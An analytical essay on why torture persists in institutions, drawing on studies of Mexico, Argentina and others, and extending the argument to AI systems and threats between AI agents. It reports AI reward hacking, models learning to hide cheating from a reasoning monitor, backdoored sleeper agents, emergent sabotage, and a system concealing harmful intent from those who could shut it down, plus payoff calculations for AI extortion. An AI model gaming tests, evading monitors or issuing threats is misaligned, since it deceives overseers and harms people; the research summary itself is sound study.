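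### Why torturers hide what they do

Publicity helps a torturer only if nobody who hears about the torture can punish him. *Shock & awe(ful)* (Rejali, 2008), an excerpt from the book *Torture and Democracy*, argues that dictators generally have no use for torture that leaves no marks, because they want people to see what they have done. Where judges, journalists and human rights organisations watch the police, officers who decide to use violence prefer methods that leave no evidence. Rejali's example is Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police officers beat in 1991 while a bystander filmed them. The beating led to riots, but few people noticed that an officer had also shocked King three times with a Taser.

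In the Harper's interview *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008), Rejali says that after the Second World War, authoritarian governments also moved towards torture that leaves no marks, as their legitimacy and foreign aid came to depend on appearing not to torture. In *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker* (2002), he quotes an officer who stopped a beating because scars would bring complaints from Amnesty International. Rejali finds some hope in this, since leaders who hide torture must think that somebody is watching and might act.

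However, elections don't seem to have the same effect as courts. In *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018) studied Amnesty International's torture allegations with a statistical model that allows for torture Amnesty never heard about. Countries with contested elections had more torture that leaves scars, while countries with powerful courts had more of the kind that doesn't. They argue that governments mostly torture people whom voters find threatening, so a government that answers to voters has little reason to hide the torture from them. Judges protect unpopular people too, so a government that answers to judges needs to be able to deny what it did.

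An earlier version of this research, Moore's *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, reports that free and fair elections were associated with less hidden torture as well as more scarring torture, and that independent courts were associated with the reverse. Moore had expected elections to make no difference and wrote that he hadn't fully accepted the result. He and his co-author had tried to make it disappear by adding other variables, and they weren't satisfied with their statistical model at the time. He also describes a survey in which 23% of Americans said that at least one of four kinds of official, such as police officers or judges, should be allowed to whip detainees. The survey makes the explanation more plausible, but data from one country can't show why countries differ.

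These findings narrow Rejali's claim more than they contradict it. Most democracies have both elections and courts, but the pressure to hide torture seems to come from courts and other monitors. The evidence on hidden torture is the weakest part of the comparison. Countries with good courts probably have more lawyers who can document injuries that leave no mark, so reporting bias could explain part of the result. The later model is designed to correct for unreported torture, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the unreported cases.

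### When a cruel act works as a signal

These cases suggest three conditions for a cruel act to work as a signal. The audience must be uncertain about the sender, it must be able to observe the act, and the act must cost a bluffing sender more than a sincere one. Let *v* be what the sender gains if the audience is convinced, and *o* the chance that the audience finds out about the act. The sincere sender goes ahead and the bluffing one doesn't if

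*cost to a sincere sender < o × v < cost to a bluffing sender.*

If the audience has already made up its mind, *v* is zero and the sender has nothing to gain. If the two costs are the same, either both kinds of sender signal or neither does, and the audience learns nothing. The costs include any expected punishment, which depends on monitoring.

Suppose a sender gains 50 by convincing an audience, which has an 80% chance of finding out about the act, so the expected gain is 40. A sincere sender loses 10 by committing the act and a bluffer loses 45, so the signal works because only the sincere sender comes out ahead. If a court then has a 50% chance of imposing a penalty of 80, both can expect to lose another 40, and even the sincere sender would lose 50 to gain 40. Acting in secret might reduce the chance of punishment to 5%, which brings the sincere sender's expected loss down to 14. But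 if secrecy also reduces the audience's chance of finding out to 20%, the expected gain is only 10. A government that still tortures people in secret under these conditions probably wants something other than a signal, such as confessions.

A government that tortures to frighten its opponents would do best if they knew about the torture but the courts couldn't prove it. Using methods that leave no marks can hide torture from a judge, but it can also hide it from the people the government wanted to frighten. Rejali argues that victims without scars often have trouble convincing even their families and communities that they were tortured.

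Even where cruelty would work as a signal, something painless might work as well. A ruler who wants to show that he won't flee, for example, could keep his family and savings in the country. Cruelty is hardest to replace when the sender needs to prove that he is willing to hurt people, because an audience that doubts this may believe it only after he has hurt someone.

### An AI system that could show its code

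Suppose an AI system could prove its intentions by showing an opponent its code, or a commitment that it couldn't later undo. If the opponent can check the proof, it is no longer uncertain about what the system will do, and *v* falls to zero. The system could still hurt someone in front of the opponent, which would satisfy the condition of observability, but the opponent would learn nothing new. An AI system that can prove its intentions therefore has no reason to use cruelty to signal them. (It might still have a reason to carry out a threat it has committed itself to, which is a separate problem in conflicts between AI systems.)

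The opponent might still doubt that the system is *able* to do what it intends. A demonstration could settle this without a victim who can suffer. For example, a system could prove that it can shut down a power grid by doing so for a minute at night in an empty district. The system might also have several audiences. Another AI system might be able to check a proof that the residents of a city can't understand, and the residents would remain uncertain unless they trusted somebody who had checked it.

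If the opponent can't trust the proof, it is in a position more like that of the merchant crew looking at a black flag. The system could display one program and run another, much as some coast guards flew the flag and kept their government papers ready. If a bluffing system can produce the display as easily as a sincere one, the opponent learns nothing from it and is uncertain again. The system may then look for a signal that is harder to fake.

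Whether cruelty would be that signal depends partly on the victim. People can often confirm that a human being has been hurt. But if the victim is a digital mind, an opponent who can't verify which program the system is running probably can't verify that the victim is real and suffering either. The system could show a recording, or a program that imitates distress without feeling it. The opponent's distrust, which made the system look for another signal, would make this one unconvincing too.

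The cost condition is also hard for an AI system to meet. Cruelty reveals a human ruler's determination partly because revulsion or fear of prosecution would deter a less determined one. If an AI system feels no revulsion and nobody can punish it, it loses almost nothing by hurting someone, whether or not it is bluffing. Its opponent would learn that the system is willing to hurt people when it has little to lose, but not that it would keep fighting through heavy losses.

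Cruelty could be more informative if the opponent thought the system's training prevented it from hurting anyone. A system with that restriction couldn't carry out a cruel act, or could do so only by seriously setting back its own goals, so one such act would show that the restriction was missing. The act would also warn everyone who could shut the system down. A system that still depended on those people would have a strong reason to hide what it was willing to do.

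## How torture outlasts its purpose inside institutions

A government that has started to torture usually carries on. Conrad and Moore (2010) found in *What Stops the Torture?* that a state whose agents torture in one year has a 93% chance of doing so again the next year. If that chance stayed the same, about half of the states that torture today would torture in every one of the next ten years.

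Persistence alone doesn't show that torture has lost its purpose. In a ten-year war, a government may have the same reason to torture at the end as at the start. The 93% also includes states that cut back from thousands of victims to a few dozen. Institutional drift covers only cases where a practice continues or spreads after its original purpose has faded. Identifying those cases requires looking at who inside the institution still gains from the practice.

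Conrad and Moore treat torture as a principal-agent problem, in which the people who give orders and the people who carry them out may have different interests and knowledge. Leaders can't watch every cell, so torture tends to stop only when they create institutions that discourage jailers and interrogators from using it, and leaders don't always want to. States rarely stop while they face violent dissent. Once the violence ends, states with popular suffrage and a free press are considerably more likely to stop, presumably because voters can find out what happened and punish the leaders who allowed it. But states with more veto points, meaning more bodies that must agree to a change of policy, are less likely to stop, because a body such as a legislature can block a law that would end torture.

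### Why Mexican police tortured ordinary suspects

Mexico shows what the agents stood to gain. The party that had ruled for over six decades lost the presidency in 2000, yet police and prosecutors kept torturing people for years. Magaloni and Rodriguez, who used the survey of Mexican prisoners described earlier, argue that political leaders often hadn't ordered it. The old regime tortured its political enemies, but torture had also become the normal way to prosecute crimes such as theft.

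The courts made this possible. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that if a defendant changed his story in front of a judge, his earlier statement should count for more because it was more spontaneous. In 1980 it held that signs of physical mistreatment didn't invalidate a confession if other evidence in the file supported it. Judges mostly worked from that file, which prosecutors had written, and many never heard the defendant's own version.

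A confession therefore closed a case and counted towards an officer's bonus for solved murders whether or not it was true. Rejali told Harper's that false confessions serve many other state purposes just as well as true ones. Stalin wanted show trials that blamed saboteurs for his failures, and secret police can use a false confession to blackmail a prisoner into informing.

Magaloni and Rodriguez argue that institutions that relied on coerced confessions also never invested in the ability to investigate, so they couldn't tell criminals from innocent people. One officer in Mexico City told them he had been trained to arrest people in order to investigate them. After a few decades of this, an officer who says he can't solve crimes without force may be right about his own police station.

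The same thing could happen to an agency that started out with better methods. *Torture in Counterterrorism* (Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe, 2010) models an agency that may torture suspects only when the evidence against them is strong. This rule gives the agency a reason to work harder at its other methods, which may produce the evidence it needs to use torture, but also a reason to neglect them, because it can fall back on torture if they fail. Either effect can be larger. Mexican courts required so little evidence that the first effect can hardly have mattered there.

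In *Torture and Democracy* (2008), a talk published by Carnegie Council, Rejali estimates that national emergencies account for only about a third of the cases in which democracies turn to torture. He gives Japan as an example of torture without an emergency. Its police could hold a suspect for 24 days, release him and arrest him again on the same charge, and 86% of crimes ended in a full confession, compared with 30 to 40% in the United States, England and France. The Japanese bar association has found a number of torture cases since the 1970s.

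A rule against coerced confessions may not remove the demand for them either. Rejali describes experiments by the psychologist Saul Kassin, who told mock jurors that a confession was coerced and that the law forbade them to consider it. They said they had ignored the confession, but it still influenced their verdicts.

### What soldiers and judges changed

In 2006 Mexico's president declared war on the drug gangs and began sending soldiers and federal police into some states to help the local police. Magaloni and Rodriguez compared prisoners arrested during these joint operations with prisoners arrested in other places and times. The operations raised the rate of torture by five to ten percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that also accounts for local wars between gangs, so part of the higher figure may reflect the violence that brought the soldiers in.

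Soldiers tortured more than anyone else. About 70% of the people they arrested reported institutionalised torture, compared with 47% of those arrested by municipal police. But torture by the regular police rose too. Magaloni and Rodriguez think the police adopted the soldiers' equipment, tactics and habit of treating suspects as enemies. The survey can't confirm this because prisoners reported what happened to them, not what the officers were thinking. The police may instead have concluded that nobody would punish them during a war.

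A justice reform had the opposite effect. Congress passed it in 2008, and the states in the study introduced it on 65 different dates between 2014 and June 2016. Magaloni and Rodriguez could therefore compare districts that had it with districts that didn't yet. Under the new rules, a confession counts only if the suspect's lawyer was present. A judge checks whether each arrest was legal and must release the suspect if it wasn't.

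The reform reduced torture, beatings and threats by four to eight percentage points, or up to 23% of their earlier level. A simple comparison of prisoners before and after the reform shows a much bigger fall in institutionalised torture, from 56% to 38%. But torture had been declining since about 2012, so the reform doesn't account for all of that fall.

The fall was largest where we would expect it to be if officers tortured to get confessions. Torture fell by about ten points among people arrested by the ministerial police, who work for the prosecutors and are the most likely to extract confessions, but did not detectably change among people arrested by municipal police. The reform also made almost no difference for people accused of offences linked to organised crime. The law protects these suspects less, and prosecutors can hold some of them for up to 80 days without charge. If officers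 had tortured mainly out of cruelty, it would be hard to explain why a rule about what a judge may read affected the ministerial police so much more than the others.

If judges released suspects because the police had tortured them, a survey of prisoners would exclude those victims and overstate the fall in torture. Magaloni and Rodriguez found that changes in the kinds of people the police arrested after the reform explained little of the fall, but their check doesn't cover suspects whom judges released.

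### From torture to planted evidence

After the reform changed what a judge would accept, the police and prosecutors still had to deliver the same results. In *Fabricated justice*, Magaloni and Salmón used a second prison survey, from 2021, to find out how officials adapted. The share of prisoners who were tortured fell by 8.5 points, from 58% to about 50%. The share of convicted prisoners who said that the prosecution had used drugs or weapons as evidence against them rose from 17% to about 20%. Convictions for drug trafficking rose by two points.

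Magaloni and Salmón believe that the police were planting the drugs and weapons. Salmón spent eighteen months with prosecutors in Mexico City, who talked openly about fabricating cases and had their own slang for it. One police officer said, "Before, we pressured the person. Now we pressure the paperwork." In one office, the same woman played the victim in several robbery cases under different names. When judges became more lenient about drug dealing, another office fabricated more cases of violent robbery. Homicide cases were harder to fabricate because they usually require a body.

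The pressure came from prosecutors' superiors. The head of one office showed Salmón a monthly evaluation, signed by the state attorney, that favoured more indictments and fewer rejected arrests. A prosecutor who refused to accept fabricated evidence said her superiors had moved her to a cold-case unit. She had once asked officers how a man too drunk to walk could have committed a robbery, and her supervisor told her to go ahead with the case.

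To see why an officer might switch methods, suppose a conviction is worth 10 to him, and each method requires some effort and exposes him to some risk.

| Method | Chance of conviction | Cost to the officer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced confession, before the reform | 90% | 1 | 8 |
| Coerced confession, after the reform | 20% | 3 | −1 |
| Planted evidence | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Proper investigation | 30% | 2 | 1 |

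After the reform, torture is no longer worthwhile for the officer, so he plants evidence instead. He will investigate only if investigations succeed more than 70% of the time, or if planting evidence carries an expected penalty of more than 4. If the government bans each abuse as it comes to light but keeps rewarding convictions, he will look for the next easiest abuse.

The evidence for planting is weaker than the evidence for the fall in torture. The statistics show a change that planting could explain, but the survey recorded only whether the prosecution had presented drugs or weapons, not whether they had been planted. Police who can no longer use confessions might instead start collecting genuine evidence. The statistical analysis also leaves out Mexico City, where Salmón saw planting during fieldwork, because the city introduced the reform one type of crime at a time.

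The 8.5-point estimate may also be too high. Magaloni and Salmón repeated their analysis with false start dates, which should show no effect. With a start date two years early, they still found a statistically significant four-point fall in torture, although they write that none of these tests was significant. Torture may already have been falling in those districts before the reform. The same test in the earlier study found no effect, which is some reassurance that the reform made a difference.

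Even so, the two studies fit an instrumental explanation well. Many officers gave up torture when it stopped producing convictions. People who wanted suffering for its own sake would have had no reason to stop then. But what replaces torture is not always less violent. Police killings in Venezuela increased when the country strengthened suspects' rights, according to research that both studies cite.

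### How a limited practice widens

Supporters of torture usually want to confine it to a few prisoners and a few approved techniques. Rejali argues in his book that it spreads to more people and becomes more severe than those who authorised it intended. This happens partly because torture changes the staff. He told Harper's that many decent professionals leave when a state begins to torture, and that those who stay create a culture of impunity. Their other skills also decline, because violence is quicker and easier than careful interrogation. Once an institution has the rooms and the trained people, hurting one more prisoner takes little extra effort.

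Torture can become more severe because interrogators have trouble recognising when it has failed. If a prisoner talks, the method seems to have worked, and if he stays silent, the interrogator can conclude that the treatment was too mild, though the prisoner may know nothing. An institution that never checks whether its silent prisoners knew anything can become harsher for years without learning from its failures.

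This isn't inevitable, to judge by the Inquisition's court in Toledo, which kept records and tortured only a small minority of its suspects.

Torture also moves between institutions. In his Carnegie Council talk, Rejali compares it to a craft that people learn by apprenticeship. Soldiers who had tortured prisoners in the Philippines came home and became police officers, and a method from that war appeared across the American South between 1902 and 1920. In Chicago, a Vietnam veteran named Jon Burge and 50 to 60 detectives under his command coerced confessions from 1972 to 1994, using techniques that were well known in the Mekong Delta in the 1960s. Confessions were still useful to detectives after the war ended. Rejali says that the effects of torture in a war last about twenty years, which seems to be a rule of thumb drawn from cases like these.

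New leaders don't necessarily end torture. Iranians joined the revolution of 1978–79 partly because the Shah's police tortured prisoners, but torture continued after he was gone. Rejali thinks that frightened governments use the methods their enemies used. In his view, most police torture in the United States stopped in the 1940s and 1950s because leaders set clear rules and punished even slight violations.

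### Rules that are too vague

In *The Persistence of Torture*, d'Ambruoso (2016) asks why the United States tortured prisoners in the Philippine-American War, during the Cold War and after 2001, although it condemned torture throughout. He argues that this is partly because clear rules are hard to write, since nobody can say exactly where torture begins. If an hour of some painful treatment is allowed and a week of it is torture, no particular hour marks the change. An interrogator can therefore call his method something milder, or point out that the enemy does worse.

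Small steps can add up under a rule like this. If each new team of interrogators goes only 10% further than the last, the treatment after ten teams is about 2.6 times as severe as it was at the start. Human Rights Watch similarly warns that degrading treatment gives way to torture, and that the consequences are hard to limit once someone has breached the norm.

d'Ambruoso adds that the ban may itself make torture attractive. Some officials believe that people who break the rules have an advantage in war, so a method that everyone condemns looks like one that must work. Vague rules then let them believe that their own version is harsh enough to be effective and mild enough to be legal.

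His evidence shows how people justified torture better than it shows what caused it. The hearings and letters from the end of the Philippine war are full of comparisons with the enemy's cruelty, but he has less evidence that soldiers reasoned this way at the time. Vietnam only partly fits the theory, because many soldiers there tortured out of anger, revenge and racism, and later admitted that it was torture. Need doesn't explain the timing in the Philippines either, since some of the army's most brutal conduct came in 1901 and 1902, when it had all but won.

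### Officers with careers to save

An institution that hurts people needs staff who will do it. Rejali says that real organisations choose these people for their loyalty and avoid sadists, who get carried away and ignore the rules. This differs from the interrogation model, in which an employer might want a torturer who slightly enjoys the work.

Scharpf and Gläßel argue in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that some of this loyalty comes from fear for one's career. They studied all 4,287 army officers from whom Argentina's dictatorship could recruit for Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit behind thousands of disappearances between 1975 and 1983. The army promoted officers on merit and forced out those it repeatedly passed over. An officer with poor academy grades was unlikely to get the advanced training he needed for a senior post. Secret police work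 was unpleasant and stigmatized, so his more successful colleagues avoided it, and he could prove his commitment by doing it.

In the records, an infantry officer who graduated at the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9% for one who graduated at the bottom. Many members later gained access to the war college, and some went on to posts in the police or civilian intelligence.

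The data show which officers joined the battalion but not which of them tortured more once there. They also can't fully separate the officers' ambition from the general staff's choices. Officers could ask to join, but the general staff decided, and it may have sent weak officers there because it valued them less elsewhere. Scharpf and Gläßel's theory allows for some of this, since they expect rulers to welcome mediocre officers, who have fewer other options and are less likely to turn against the ruler.

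Their later book extends the argument to 15,000 Argentine officers and to cases from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) reports the book's finding that officers with stalled careers may join either a repressive unit or a coup. The book also argues that promotion on merit is no safeguard, because a competitive system always produces losers who need another way up. Such officers gain by showing zeal, whether or not the regime still has dangerous enemies.

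### What could play these roles in AI systems

AI systems do not receive bonuses or promotions, so the claim that they could drift towards cruelty as police forces have is conjecture. Researchers have good evidence for some parts of this process, but their experiments mostly involved computer code and harmless preferences rather than victims.

The best-supported part is the reward for a measured result. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system can learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that learned to make the tests of its code pass without writing code that worked. The passed tests counted as success anyway, much as a coerced confession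 can count as a result whether or not it is true.

They then had another model check the system's written reasoning for signs of cheating, which caught a lot of it. But when they also penalised the system in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. This closely resembles what happened in Mexico. The overseers punished the misconduct they could see, but the score still depended on the result, and some of the misconduct moved to where they couldn't see it.

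Reward hacking would become cruel only if suffering raised the score. Suppose a company trains an AI system to collect debts and rewards it according to how much people repay. If frightened people repay more, training would favour frightening messages, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The system would be in the same position as the officer who gets a bonus for solved murders.

An AI system might also be slower to stop than the officer. He tortures for a reward, so he gives it up when he sees that judges reject the confessions. Training changes how a system behaves, and that behaviour can continue after the scoring ends, even if the system expects no reward. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard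 safety training, especially in the largest models. The researchers trained it in deliberately, so the experiment shows that a bad disposition *can* last, but it doesn't show that one that arises by accident usually will.

Some evidence suggests that misconduct can also spread in AI models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Explicitly telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this spread, whereas in d'Ambruoso's account vague permission helps torture to grow. One possible reason for the spread is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to disregard instructions more generally.

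New models could inherit a practice from older ones, much as apprentices do from their teachers, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Training a second model on those numbers increased its preference for owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models had started from the same base model or a very similar one. Nobody knows whether a tendency to threaten people would pass down this way, but if it did, a developer who checked the training data for threats might not find any. A government can't restore its police to an earlier state, but developers can keep an old version of a model and go back to it.

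The least tested possibility is that many AI agents could divide a cruel task among themselves. In Mexico City, a police officer planted the evidence, a prosecutor certified it, and a judge who may not have known it was planted approved it. In the debt company, one agent might set the repayment targets, another choose whom to contact, and a third write the messages, without any of them seeing how the messages affect the person who receives them.

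Dividing the work also creates more chances for someone to refuse, as the prosecutor did with the drunk man. Whether refusals help depends on what happens to those who refuse. If the company replaces the agents with the lowest scores, and refusing lowers the score, the remaining agents will be those that comply. Replacing agents this way would have the same effect as career pressure did in Argentina, even if no agent were ambitious or afraid for its job. The company could prevent this by leaving justified refusals out of the score, but it would then need someone other than the agents' manager to decide which refusals were justified.

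## Threats of suffering in conflicts between AI systems

An AI system that doesn't care about suffering may still threaten to cause it because its opponent cares, or because the opponent works for a company or government that does. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a system that controls financial resources and infers its goals from human preferences. Another AI system that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would violate human preferences most effectively, such as killing people, if it had the power.

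If the opponent gives in, the threatener gets what it wanted and nobody gets hurt. If the opponent refuses, carrying out the threat uses resources and no longer brings the concession, so the threatener needs some other reason to go through with it, usually an earlier commitment or a reputation it wants to keep for the next opponent.

### When a threat is worth making

Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, *p* the chance that it does, and *c* the cost of carrying out the threat after a refusal. If the threatener always does what it threatened, the threat is worth making when

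*pG − (1 − p)c > 0,*

which means that *p* must be greater than *c*/(*G* + *c*). With G = 100 and c = 10, the threatener breaks even if about 9% of targets give in. With c = 1, about 1% is enough.

Suppose a system could threaten 1,000 separate targets with G = 100, and 5% of them would give in.

| Cost of carrying out a threat | Break-even chance | Average gain per threat | Threats carried out |
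|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | −42.5 | 0 (not worth making) |
| 10 | 9% | −4.5 | 0 (not worth making) |
| 1 | 1% | 4.05 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 950 |

At a cost of 10, the system makes no threats and nobody suffers. At a cost of 1, it threatens all 1,000 targets, gains from the 50 that give in, and carries out its threats against the other 950. If 95% of targets gave in, it would carry out only 50 threats. When the cost is low, threats therefore cause the most suffering if nearly all targets refuse but just enough give in to keep the threats profitable.

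A low *c* also makes a threat easier to believe, since the threatener saves little by backing down. But *c* includes electricity, equipment, and any losses if other agents retaliate or refuse to trade with a known extortionist. It could therefore be high while powerful observers are watching, even for a threat that takes a few seconds of computing. The threat also has to beat the best painless alternative. When *c* is 1, the threat earns about 4, so a system that could make a trade worth 5 would do better to trade, unless it could do both.

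### Why capable agents might still fight

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than if the target had refused and the threatener had then done nothing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explain why very capable agents might still fail to avoid such outcomes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human capabilities.) They call a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. They argue that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in a costly conflict only because of private information, an inability to commit to peace, or miscoordination. Some agents may also have preferences that make conflict attractive to them.

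Private information matters because each side has to guess how much the other will bear. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, adapt a model of war to show this. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, but A doesn't know which it is. War is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak B and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a strong B, so a weak B would accept 20% of the territory and a strong B would insist on 60%. If A thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that B is strong, it does best to offer 20% and risk a war.

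B could let A's inspectors see its army. If the inspectors would learn nothing else, a strong B would let them in, and A could conclude that any B that kept them out was weak. But suppose the inspectors would also find a vulnerability that A could attack. An inspection would raise A's offer to a strong B only to 60%, which is no better for B than war, and A would also attack the vulnerability. So B keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight.

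The inability to commit can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. If one AI system is about to become much more powerful than its rival, it might sincerely want to promise not to exploit its new strength. If it can't make the promise binding, the rival may attack while it still has a chance.

Miscoordination happens when agents choose their strategies without knowing what the others have chosen. Two systems may each commit to punishing any opponent that refuses its terms, because each thinks the other will probably give way. If both are wrong, each has to punish the other.

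The preferences that encourage conflict include spite and a taste for risk. In the threat condition, spite effectively reduces *c*. If a threatener loses 10 by carrying out a threat but values its opponent's frustration at 9, its net loss is only 1, and its break-even chance falls from 9% to 1%. Training could produce such an agent if, for example, developers keep whichever systems score highest relative to their opponents. A system can then succeed by lowering an opponent's score, even if this also lowers its own. Clifton and colleagues also suggest that a system could learn aggressive habits from data about human preferences if it fails to correct for biases that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

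### Whether AI systems could disclose and commit their way to peace

AI systems may be much better than states at solving the problems of information and commitment. Clifton and colleagues describe two possible methods. Each system could copy itself and let the other inspect the copy until satisfied. Or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other to keep its word.

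Disclosure can also be conditional. In the war example, B could admit the inspectors only if A has already committed to offer 70% of the territory and to leave the weak point alone. A then gets 0.3 and B gets 0.7, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 if a strong B went to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. They also describe computer programs that could disclose conditionally by simulating each other. Each program discloses its information and cooperates if the other does the same. To avoid simulating each other forever, the programs occasionally cooperate without checking, which leaves them slightly exploitable.

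This could matter a lot for AI systems, because a system may be unable to reveal only the relevant part of itself. If it hands over its source code or all the parameters of its neural network to show its intentions, the other side may find weaknesses to exploit. But the proof shows only that peaceful agreements exist. The agents may still fail to settle on one, because many ways of dividing the territory are equilibria, and A and B prefer different ones.

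Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why the optimistic view may be wrong. A system whose rivals are catching up might not have time to build a more transparent successor. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. And some agents may be too complex to disclose their intentions compactly, so others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. It is also unclear how a system would know that its opponent was running the copy it had inspected.

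Even perfect disclosure may come too late to prevent incompatible demands. In an example from an April 2026 research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems can each build a successor that must demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has built. Both might lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But an opponent that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so both systems may prefer to leave it out.

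Making commitments only somewhat more credible can lead to more threats being carried out. Suppose again that c = 10, and that most targets treat threats as bluffs, so only 5% would give in. No threat is then worth making. If a better commitment device raises this share to 30%, the threatener gains 23 on average from each threat, but has to carry out 70% of them. Executed threats become rare again only when nearly every target gives in.

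### Refusing every threat

If a target refuses all threats and the threatener knows it, *p* is zero and the threat isn't worth making. Refusing all threats is the simplest remedy, and it may be the best one against a well-informed threatener that hasn't yet committed itself.

A policy of refusing to give in works less well when threateners can't tell who will refuse. In the table above, 95% of targets refuse, but the system threatens them anyway because it can't distinguish them from the other 5%. The people who get hurt may also have had no say in the refusal. A threatener might also commit in advance to ignoring such policies. If it then meets a target that has committed never to give in, neither backs down and the threatener carries out the threat.

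Baumann raises a different objection. A policy that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish anyone who adopts it, to discourage others. They would aim the punishment at something the target really cares about. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks such policies might still be valuable.

A target also has to recognise threats to refuse them, and Baumann notes that they are quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. For example, a supplier who says she will stop deliveries unless she gets a higher price may be threatening her customer or just negotiating. An agent that treated every such statement as a threat would miss many good deals.

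### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to give the target a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something harmless. Bargaining power and the threatener's chance of success stay the same, but any threat carried out after a refusal is directed at the harmless thing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann coined the term in 2017.

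In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice is as likely to pay as before, and making the sphere is as burdensome for Bob as murder would be, then *p*, *G* and *c* are all unchanged and he has no reason to object. If she refuses, Bob makes the sphere instead of killing her. Alice still loses money whenever she gives in, so a surrogate goal reduces the harm from executed threats but doesn't stop extortion.

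Few people could change their goals like this, but developers might be able to build an AI system with a surrogate goal from the start. They would have to choose it carefully. A platinum sphere of that size almost never occurs naturally, so the goal won't distract Alice from the rest of her life. The goal is also unrelated to her survival. If she had chosen "prevent murder" instead, Bob could have threatened both her surrogate goal and her original goals by threatening to kill her. Alice might be safer still if she cared more about bigger spheres, because Bob could then strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one, without needing to add a death threat.

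The two threats also have to cost Bob about the same. If platinum became scarce, he might go back to threatening Alice's life, and if it became very cheap, he might threaten her more often. Alice may not know what the costs are. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener that knows its own costs for each threat, such as lost reputation, better than its target does. Suppose Alice thinks either threat would cost Bob 10, but Bob knows that killing her would cost him only 8. He will then threaten her life. Alice could become more willing to pay when he threatens to make the sphere, so that he prefers that threat, but she would then lose more money to extortion.

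Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a conflict between two of these requirements. People often infer others' goals from their actions. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, so Bob can see that she wants to live. But ideally she never uses resources on her surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres, so Bob has no evidence that she cares about them and may threaten her life instead. An AI system could avoid this problem if others could inspect its goals directly. Surrogate goals therefore depend on the same kind of transparency as the other peaceful solutions.

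### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni argues that this approach is unusually robust because it can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agents to agree on what is fair.

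*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose whether to dare or to swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and if both dare, they crash. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. A sensible second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for them.

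Before they play, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the papers determine what they do. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. In every other case the second player concedes and the first pays them part of the 8.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
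| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. We expect them to make the same choices, and whatever they choose, neither is worse off. They don't have to agree on who would have backed down, which they are least likely to agree on. If both dare, they may still crash, but a crash is less likely than it was in the original game.

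Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for such agreements in randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other substantially increased how often an improvement existed and how much the players gained. But payments also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because they allow one player to gain at the other's expense. Two AI systems could therefore agree to avoid the worst outcome and still fight over how to do it.

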